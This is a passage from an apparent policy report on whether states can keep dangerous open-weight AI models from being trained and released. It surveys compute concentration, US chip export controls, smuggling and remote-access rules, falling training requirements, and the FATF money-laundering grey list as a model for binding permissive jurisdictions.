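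No outsider can check how Beijing applies the rules. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, the closest thing they have to a joint arrangement. Such a channel lets one government warn the other that something has gone wrong, but does not oblige either to stop a release. Li (2026) had written in July, in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, that the coming talks showed the rivalry changing more than easing, with both governments tightening control over frontier AI. That description fitted events in November, when the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power in other countries' data centres, days before President Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

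Even a firm Chinese ban would apply only to future releases, since the draft does not cover models that are already public. Rio de Janeiro's city government was able to publish a model two days after the American order because it could build on Qwen's public weights. People will keep adapting GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 whatever the Chinese government decides. China can still withhold the next generation of models, but that would help only if no other country with enough computing power trained and published an equivalent.

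## Which states could host dangerous training

Training an equivalent model from scratch takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and most countries have far fewer. In 2024, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at Oxford counted the cloud regions where companies rent out computing power to the public (reported in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). They found that only 39 countries had a cloud region, and only 30 had one with GPUs, the processors that train AI models. The United States and China had 49 GPU regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52.

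Counting regions makes computing power look more evenly spread than it is, because a region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand new ones. The research institute Epoch AI measured performance instead, and in 2025 it estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so they do not show that China's share has fallen.

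Construction plans support the same conclusion. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) reports that the United States had 67% of the world's AI data centre electrical capacity in 2024 and would have 73% of the capacity that companies plan for 2030. The ten largest national markets would hold 93% by then. China comes second with only 5%, which is surely too low, since the projection relies on plans that companies have made public.

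The Gulf states are the most likely newcomers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Alexander (2026) had finished an optimistic assessment of their prospects in late February and still thought them well placed after the war in Iran, as the title *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* indicates. But Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment.

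### How many chips one run takes

A small share of the world's chips may still be enough to train a dangerous model. Suppose the model takes 10²⁶ operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. That is ten times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. In 90 days, one chip would therefore perform

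4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

and the run would need about 32,000 of them. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s by the count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so 32,000 is only about 0.2% of the total. A country with one-fiftieth of China's share would have enough on paper.

A run of 10²⁷ operations, which is probably closer to what the leading models of 2026 required, would take 320,000 chips, or nearly 2% of the world total. Very few countries other than the United States and China have that many. Those two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models as of August 2026, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

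The government of the country where the chips are located may also have little control over them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the US government can give orders to all five. An American company's data centre in Malaysia therefore does not give Malaysia a practical ability to host a training run that the United States opposes. A data centre owned by a Gulf state's investment fund comes closer to giving that state this ability, although the fund still needs a supplier for the chips.

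### The supply of chips as a chokepoint

Hosting dangerous training is difficult without the consent of a few governments. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the leading ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists only Samsung and Intel as other makers of cutting-edge logic chips. The most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A country that cannot buy AI chips would have to reproduce much of this supply chain, which China has been trying to do for years at great expense.

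The United States has used this chokepoint since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict a sale from Taiwan to a third country without the consent of the buyer's government. A few supplier states can therefore limit the number of capable jurisdictions without a treaty, if they want to and agree among themselves.

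The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that each country in the rule's middle tier, which ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The cap would have kept these countries from doing the largest runs, but many of them could still have done one of that size.

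After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. The chokepoint therefore depends heavily on one government, whose policy can change with an election. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict controls backfire because they speed up the rival's efforts to make its own chips, while lax ones lead to constant evasion.

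### Smuggled, purchased and home-made chips

Smugglers have moved many chips past the American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported as diverted or missing in indictments and investigative reporting by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is higher, at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because much smuggling goes undetected. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and enough for twenty simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

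Trade statistics support a large total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI thinks is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Individual cases are much smaller:

| Case | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Order for servers with 2,400 H100s, for a customer in China | $120 million | Known from press reports |
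| Second order to China | $103 million | Known from press reports |
| Servers suspected of diversion through Singapore | $390 million | Three arrests |
| Network shipping H100s and H200s with false paperwork, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | US Justice Department broke up the network by December 2025 |

The first three cases come from CNAS (2025) and the last from Gomes. They suggest that smuggling helps a large buyer with many intermediaries more than it would help a small permissive state. At the price in the first case, about $50,000 a chip including the server, 32,000 H100s would cost $1.6 billion. A small state would have to bring in more than thirteen shipments the size of the one in that case, then run all the chips in one place, where they would use as much electricity as a town.

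China can also buy some advanced chips legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). The next day President Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips, which works as an export fee on those that pass through the United States on their way to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China. The American controls were always mainly about competition with China, and the willingness to allow sales for a quarter of the revenue makes them a weak safeguard against misuse.

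In November 2025 Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). Chinese chipmakers still produce too few chips to replace foreign ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's in Tennessee.

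Even with these controls, China has enough chips for one dangerous training run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes two estimates, one from chip supply and one from Chinese companies' demand, and both come to about 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Controls have slowed China and left it with fewer chips than it would otherwise have, but it is still clearly a capable jurisdiction. They have probably done more to limit the number of other capable states, because no other country subject to them has China's money, engineers and industry.

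### Renting abroad and the rule of 16 November

ChinaTalk's supply estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. Renting was a large gap in the American controls until November 2026. The controls applied to where a chip was sent but largely not to who used it remotely, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same one in Indonesia.

Many Chinese companies rented computing power abroad openly. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described more than $21 billion of investment in AI data centres across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it for Chinese customers who had reserved the computing power for five to seven years. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* mentions $1.2 billion in contracts that gave the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. Cloud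 companies do not publish the total, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

Congress had been working on a remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote use of a chip much as it controls a shipment. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In November the Commerce Department acted without it by attaching conditions to the chips in the data centre.

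Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed on 16 November and that took effect on the 19th. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American chip rules, or about 760 H100s at Rhodium Group's conversion rate. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days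 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on them. In a prominent case in Singapore, the data centre company Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

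BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The method matters more to the weakest-link argument than the target does, because the United States has set a condition on who may train in a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia having to sign anything. But the condition concerns the customer's nationality, so a reckless laboratory with no Chinese parent can rent as many chips in Malaysia as its provider will supply. A rule against misuse could work through the same licences, but the conditions would have to cover what the customer is training and what safeguards the model will have.

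### Cheaper training

Chip controls work only while dangerous training needs many chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford to reach any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Each developer can also do more with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore still reach new capabilities first and stay ahead, while older capabilities spread to others.

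The effect on the run of 10²⁶ operations is large. Assume that better methods cut the computing power needed for the same performance threefold every year. After four years the requirement would be

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The threefold rate is an assumption, but it is close to published estimates. The tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues cited works out at 3.2 times a year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models need for a given performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range from just under twofold to just over fivefold. Over four years these differences add up:

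| Assumed yearly fall | Operations needed after four years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| Fivefold | 1.6 × 10²³ | 50 |

Even at the slowest rate, the run becomes feasible with the chips from a single smuggling order like the one for 2,400 H100s. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of training with 10²³ operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so at the threefold rate the run would cost a few million dollars.

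The November rule would weaken at the same pace if its threshold stayed fixed. A Chinese company limited to 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which nobody would attempt. Four years from now, at the assumed rate, it could get the same result in about seven weeks.

The table may exaggerate the spread. The estimates come from general measures of performance, and nobody has shown that the computing power needed to develop a model that can design a pathogen or attack a power grid falls at the same rate. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so poorer developers would benefit less than average from them. On the other hand, the rates above exclude distillation, which Ansari lists as one way to get comparable abilities with much less computing power.

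The performance effect is some comfort. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, which would be a 256-fold increase over four years. If that continued, the leaders would know what a model at today's dangerous level could do long before anyone else did, and they would have much better models for finding and repairing software flaws. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want the leaders to test for emerging risks and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before a capability spreads. This works well against hacking, because a repair can reach millions of computers in days, but less well against biological weapons, because even the best model cannot vaccinate people by itself.

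Some proposals would build controls into the chips, such as meters that count operations so that inspectors could check a country's claims. Ansari reports estimates that they would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If the computing power needed to train today's dangerous model falls threefold each year, training it would by then take 400 to 6,500 times less. The meters could still help to police the training of the most advanced models at that time.

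### Training spread over many sites

Most methods of detecting dangerous training assume that it happens in one huge data centre, which is easy to find because of its power supply, cooling and heat. The chips in a conventional training run must constantly exchange updates to the model, so developers have kept them close together on very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model trained by volunteers on several continents, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

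By April 2026, the largest models that Ansari could cite from start-ups training over ordinary internet connections had 10 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion, so these models were far behind the best open-weight ones. Ansari quotes researchers who find it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but thinks that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods continue to scale.

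Spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually increases it slightly, because slower connections waste some of the work. Chip controls therefore still limit such a run even where inspectors cannot see it. Spreading runs out has a larger effect on which states count as capable, because several states with 5,000 chips each could together host a run that none of them could host alone. Each government could truthfully say that nothing very big was happening on its territory. Combined with falling requirements, this would make a count of capable states much less reliable, since a dangerous run four years from now might need only 400 chips in ten places.

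### How many states a rule would have to bind

The United States and China could host the largest training runs today, and at most a handful of other countries could assemble the several hundred thousand chips needed if their suppliers agreed. Probably between ten and thirty countries could host a run of 10²⁶ operations. Ten is roughly the number with a substantial share of AI data centres, and thirty is the number that had any public GPU region in the Oxford count. The figure is likely to be nearer ten, because many of the thirty have too few chips or have them only in data centres that American companies own.

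In four years, most of the thirty states could host the same run, as could any other state that obtains 400 chips, which would cost about $20 million at smugglers' 2024 prices. If each capable state has a 98% chance each year of not permitting a dangerous release, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that none of them permits one in a given year falls from 82% with ten states to 55% with thirty. Supplier states could slow this growth by keeping chips scarce, but many universities will already own 400 chips by then.

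## The money-laundering grey list

If keeping chips scarce only delays the spread of dangerous AI models, states that want a rule against them will eventually have to get other states to adopt it too. Governments have tried to do this for decades with money laundering, which is disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it freely. A drug trafficker in Rotterdam needs only one country whose banks don't check where deposits come from. Once the money is in an account there, banks in stricter countries may accept it as an ordinary payment from abroad, so lax checks in one country weaken the defences of the others.

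Since 1989 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a small group of governments, has been trying to get every country to adopt the same defences against money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its best-known instrument is the grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring because their controls are weak. Some proposals for governing AI would copy this list. Most governments on it change their laws, but researchers disagree about why, and nobody has shown that criminals launder less money as a result.

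### Forty members and two hundred jurisdictions

The G7 set up FATF to fight the laundering of drug profits. Its remit later grew to include the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, including the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Lawfare describes it as a Paris-based body of 65 people.

Under FATF's rules, the 40 Recommendations, governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and find out who really owns each company. Without that last requirement, a launderer can hide behind a company that exists only on paper. The Recommendations are not legally binding, and each government has to write them into its own law.

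Nine regional bodies, such as GIABA in West Africa and Moneyval in much of eastern Europe, extend the Recommendations to countries outside FATF. A government that joins one commits to following the Recommendations and being evaluated by its neighbours. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF 2026), more than the United Nations has members, because it includes territories such as the British Virgin Islands.

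Governments in the network evaluate one another. A team of experts from other governments and international organisations reads a country's laws, visits to question officials and bankers, and drafts a report. The government can dispute the draft before the members adopt it at a plenary meeting. The report rates the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. It also rates results in eleven areas, such as the supervision of banks and the confiscation of criminal money, from high to low effectiveness. FATF added the effectiveness ratings in 2013 because many countries had good laws that they did not use.

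### The list of 2000

For its first decade, FATF relied almost entirely on peer pressure among its members. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that in 1991 the members could not agree even on a white list of countries with good controls. FATF went beyond peer pressure with two members that persistently broke the rules, Turkey and Austria. Austria let people open savings accounts anonymously, and in 2000 it agreed to stop after FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

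In June 2000 FATF put 15 non-members, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and the Cayman Islands, on a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories". It added eight more the next year. None of the 23 had a vote on the standards FATF used to judge them. FATF removed Russia from the list in 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003.

By 2006 FATF had removed every jurisdiction from the list, and it considered the exercise a success. But Case-Ruchala and Nance find that while some of the targets complied, others did so only in part or not at all. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised the process, and FATF's members suspended it. They began a new listing process in 2007 and gave it its present form in 2010.

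### Getting on and off the list

FATF considers a country for listing mainly because it did badly in its evaluation. In the last round of evaluations, poor marks on 20 of the 40 Recommendations or poor results in most of the eleven areas were enough to start a review. The country then had about a year to fix the worst problems. If too much remains undone, its government makes what FATF calls a high-level political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds the country to the grey list.

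According to the dates in FATF (2026), the four newest entries, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq, each joined the list 17 to 20 months after its evaluation. Kuwait's action plan has three items. The government must get estate agents and dealers in precious metals to report suspicious customers, make its register of company owners accurate, and prosecute more people who launder money by carrying cash across the border. Bosnia's plan has nine items, including more prosecutions, better supervision of notaries and real penalties for banks.

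FATF's plenary meets every February, June and October. When it judges that a country has substantially completed its plan, it sends inspectors to check that the reforms are in use and that the government still supports them. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco reached that stage in June 2026. FATF took all four off the list on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Some countries get through much faster than others:

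| Jurisdiction | Joined the grey list | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | June 2021 | Still on it, after missing every deadline |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | Off after four years |
| Cameroon | June 2023 | Still on it, after missing every deadline |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | Off after three years |
| Monaco | June 2024 | Off after 28 months |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | Off after two years |

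FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had 22 names in June. FATF seems to have removed four in October and added none, which leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The Finnish financial supervisor's summary, FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), reports that FATF will consider next steps if Vietnam has made no tangible improvement by the next plenary.

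### The blacklist

The next step can be the blacklist, officially FATF's list of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action, which has three countries on it. FATF asks all governments to apply countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. For North Korea, it asks them to make their banks close correspondent accounts, through which one bank makes payments on another's behalf, with North Korean banks. It also asks them to close any North Korean bank branches on their territory and limit business with North Koreans. For Myanmar, FATF asks only for enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and transactions.

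FATF asks for less against countries on the grey list. It wants banks to take the listing into account when they assess risk, and it opposes cutting off whole classes of customers. National law can be stricter. British banks once had to apply enhanced due diligence to customers in any country on either list. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 this automatic duty has applied only to the blacklist. A London bank must still look closely at a customer in Nairobi if it thinks the risk is high, but it no longer has to do so just because Kenya is on the grey list.

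### Banks as enforcers

Governments work hard to get off the grey list, even though FATF does not ask anyone to punish the countries on it. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks punish them anyway. A bank in Frankfurt cannot easily judge how well Angola supervises its banks, but FATF has sent experts to find out. When Angola joins the list, the Frankfurt bank may decide that lending there has become riskier and that its own regulator will question the loans if something goes wrong, so it lends less or charges more.

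Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) describes how listing creates pressure for reform inside the listed country. Local banks lose foreign credit and have more trouble making international payments, so they lobby their government for the laws that FATF wants, even though they might otherwise have opposed stricter rules. This works only if banks regard FATF as a credible judge and the country wants foreign capital enough to care about losing it.

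Morse tested the idea with data from 2010 to 2015 on 135 countries, 47 of which were on one of the lists at some point. She found that listed states criminalized terrorist financing to FATF's standard sooner than other states. The difference was greater for states with closer ties to international banking, which fits her argument. She also found that listing was associated with a fall in cross-border bank liabilities, which are mainly deposits and debt securities.

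The finding about laws has held up better than the one about money, but it does not prove that banks were responsible. A listed country has a written plan, a deadline and foreign experts checking its progress, and any of these might speed up a law even if no bank withdrew money. The stronger effect in states with closer banking ties is harder to explain this way. But a government with large international banks has more to fear from listing, so it might act faster whether or not the fear is justified.

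### Missing data and a missing effect

Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated Morse's analysis of bank liabilities and noticed how few countries were in it. Her model took account of inflation, growth, debt and several other things that might affect bank liabilities, and it dropped a country's data for any quarter in which one of these figures was missing. This reduced the data from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10.

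The model uses the logarithm of bank liabilities, so an estimated effect of b corresponds to a change of eᵇ − 1. With the reduced data, Case-Ruchala and Nance obtained b = −0.157, close to a 15% fall in liabilities during listing. Removing the extra variables but keeping the same observations hardly changed the estimate, which was −0.148. When they restored the missing observations, the estimate shrank to −0.029, a fall of about 3% that they could not distinguish from zero. The original result had depended on which countries were in the data, and listed countries with large bank liabilities were more likely to have dropped out.

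Case-Ruchala and Nance give a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% range for the full data runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of just under 1%. That rules out an average fall anywhere near 15%, but not a small one. They also looked at portfolio investment (foreign purchases of shares and bonds), because investors can sell these quickly and might react sooner. They again found no clear effect, but the range for the larger sample runs from a fall of 25% to a rise of 17%, so it doesn't rule out a great deal of harm. They have since looked at foreign direct investment and World Bank assistance, and found no effect on those either.

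Case-Ruchala and Nance's interviews suggest why banks might take little notice of the grey list. A head of compliance mentioned American, European, British and United Nations lists and said one could go on and on. The European Commission, for example, has its own mandate to identify high-risk countries, according to its *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. Banks also buy detailed information from companies that screen individual customers. The founder of one such company showed Case-Ruchala and Nance what his software found on an oil and gas company, including the people connected with it and their associates. A bank that knows this much about a customer learns little from the grey-listing of the customer's country.

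Case-Ruchala and Nance think many governments reform because they believe that listing will hurt them, whether or not it does. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were essential because they made countries fear financial harm. When Nance asked for an example of such harm, the official answered, "It's simply believed." The belief might be left over from the early 2000s, when the lists may have had more effect, or it might come from assuming that countries with large financial markets can always punish those without them.

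This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, but some of the same evidence would appear if the threat of listing were real. Governments that take the threat seriously will reform during the year before FATF decides and avoid being listed, so the listed ones may be those with the least to lose. Investors can also read a bad evaluation more than a year before the listing it leads to. If they leave then, a comparison of the quarters before and after listing will miss most of the damage. Case-Ruchala and Nance mention the related possibility that listing keeps new investors away without driving out existing ones.

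### How much capital stays away

Two studies of capital inflows do find a loss. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing lowers capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They also estimated falls of 3.0% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for portfolio investment and 3.6% for other investment, which is mostly bank loans and deposits. These add up to more than 7.6% because each was estimated separately.

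The main difficulty for any such study is that FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may avoid anyway. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method called the lasso to search a large set of economic and political variables for those that predict either listing or capital flows. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding those variables constant. This is better than choosing the variables by hand, but it cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as a corruption scandal that alarmed both FATF and investors.

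*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a smaller effect, with inflows falling by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $130–260 million in a quarter, and up to about $1 billion over a year if the loss continues. Kida and Paetzold's figure would mean a loss of about $3 billion a year.

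| Study | What it measures | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, 10 listed countries | Cross-border bank liabilities | 15% lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, 47 listed countries | Cross-border bank liabilities | 3% lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, larger sample | Portfolio investment | 6% lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | Lower by 7.6% of GDP |
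| Inter-American Development Bank | Capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because bank liabilities are an accumulated stock and inflows are additions to it. If a country's cross-border bank liabilities equal 40% of its GDP and listing reduces new bank money by 2% of GDP over a year, the stock ends the year 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is within the range consistent with Case-Ruchala and Nance's full data. A loss of 3.6% of GDP, Kida and Paetzold's figure for other investment, would make the stock 9% smaller, which is outside that range. Many countries stay on the list for two years or more, so even the smaller loss should become visible if it continued that long. Perhaps investors hold back for a few months and then return.

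The studies also cover different places and periods. Kida and Paetzold's data go back to 2000, so they include the list of non-cooperative countries, which may have frightened banks more than the later lists did. Measuring losses against GDP gives a lot of weight to small economies with large financial sectors. A billion-dollar outflow can exceed a tenth of a small offshore centre's GDP but would be trivial for Vietnam.

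The IMF figure looks too high for a typical country. A loss of 7.6% of GDP would wipe out all the normal capital inflow in many developing countries, and a collapse that large would be hard to miss in the data on individual countries that Case-Ruchala and Nance plotted. The smaller estimate is more believable. A finance minister would still want to avoid losing one or two per cent of GDP, so governments may be responding both to real harm from the market and to an exaggerated belief in that harm.

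### More laws, but perhaps not less laundering

FATF has clearly influenced national laws. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with its recommendation to criminalize money laundering. Few other non-binding rules probably have such high compliance.

Banks do not always follow the rules. Nershi cites leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank, whose staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, leaked from a law firm in Panama, revealed that banks and law firms around the world had routinely broken the rules and done business with tax evaders, corrupt officials and organised criminals. Leaks show only the misconduct that happens to become public, but researchers have also tested banks directly in field experiments. They found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires,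 with wealthy countries among the worst.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. The estimate is rough, and since no one can count successful launderers, there is no good series of figures showing whether FATF has made things better. FATF therefore has to judge countries by what it can count. Its action plans often include more investigations and prosecutions, which a government in a hurry can produce by charging small offenders whose cases are easy to prove. An inspector would then see a real increase in prosecutions even if the large launderers carried on as before.

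Pressure from the list has certainly changed more than paperwork in some cases. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 items. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, and the Pakistani authorities had detained and released him several times before. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and powerful friends, and its security services had long tolerated groups like his, so the conviction was a considerable concession to an organisation with no legal power over the country.

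### Poor countries and powerful ones

FATF listed 22 of Africa's 54 states during one round of evaluations. Many of them had few banks of any international importance and little money to spend on supervising them. A government that must train inspectors, build a register of company owners and prosecute complicated financial crimes takes the staff from other work. If foreign banks pull back, they also hurt people who had nothing to do with the weak controls, such as families who depend on money from relatives abroad. FATF tells countries not to disrupt such payments or humanitarian aid, but it does not control what the banks decide.

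Some countries still on the list are hardly permissive by choice. Haiti's government has struggled to control its own capital, yet its plan includes supervising high-risk businesses outside banking and improving records of company ownership. FATF acknowledges the country's social, economic and security problems but keeps it on the list. Training and money would probably help a country in this position more than further pressure, because fear of losing investors cannot supply the inspectors it lacks.

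FATF has responded to part of this complaint. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to focus reviews on its own members, high-income countries and countries with larger financial sectors. It now reviews the least developed countries only if it thinks they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years instead of one to improve. Africa's share of the list has also fallen quickly, mostly because countries finished their plans. FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa in October 2025, as Rosemont's *FATF* (2025) reports. African countries held 12 of the 24 places on the list before that, and 4 of 18 after October 2026.

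FATF has been easier on powerful states. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on who really owns companies, because an American company could hide its owners almost completely, but FATF did not put the country on the grey list. By contrast, Kuwait's short action plan includes improving the accuracy of a register of owners that already exists. One defence is that listing depends on a country's marks as a whole, and the American marks for prosecuting launderers and confiscating their money were good. But good marks in other areas don't stop a launderer from using an anonymous American company. In a weakest-link problem, one serious gap in a very large financial system may matter more than nine smaller ones in Bosnia.

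FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on the blacklist, but Russia is on neither list. FATF makes these decisions by consensus, so it is difficult to act against a large country that some members support. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite other scholars who think the lists reflect the interests of the strongest members more than the evidence. That is probably an overstatement, because Turkey and South Africa belonged to both FATF and the G20 when they were put on the grey list, though no G7 country has ever been on it.

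### Two states with little to lose

North Korea and Iran are the system's clearest failures. Both were under heavy American sanctions before FATF called for countermeasures, so most large Western banks already refused to deal with them. The threat of reduced foreign lending had little effect because both governments received almost none.

Iran has at least bargained with FATF, agreeing to an action plan in 2016 in return for a suspension of countermeasures. FATF restored them in full in 2020 because Iran had not done what it promised. Iran has since moved to ratify the two United Nations conventions that FATF cares most about, on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that FATF considers far too broad. FIN-FSA reports that in October 2026 FATF again offered to consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratifies and applies both conventions properly. Most of the 2016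 plan remains undone. Iran wants an exemption that would let it keep funding groups it regards as resistance movements, and it has not been willing to give that up for access to foreign banks, particularly while American sanctions would keep most banks away anyway.

Countermeasures can protect other countries even when they do not change the target's behaviour. A trafficker who puts money in a bank in Pyongyang has to get it out again to buy a house in Spain, and Spanish banks watch for payments from North Korea. Money is useful to a launderer only if careful banks eventually accept it, so those banks can contain a country that refuses every rule. It is much harder to contain a file that anyone can download. North Korea has not been fully contained either. FATF warned in October that its connections with the international financial system have grown, so some banks or payment companies evidently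 still do business with it.

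## Flags of convenience and the inspection of ships in port

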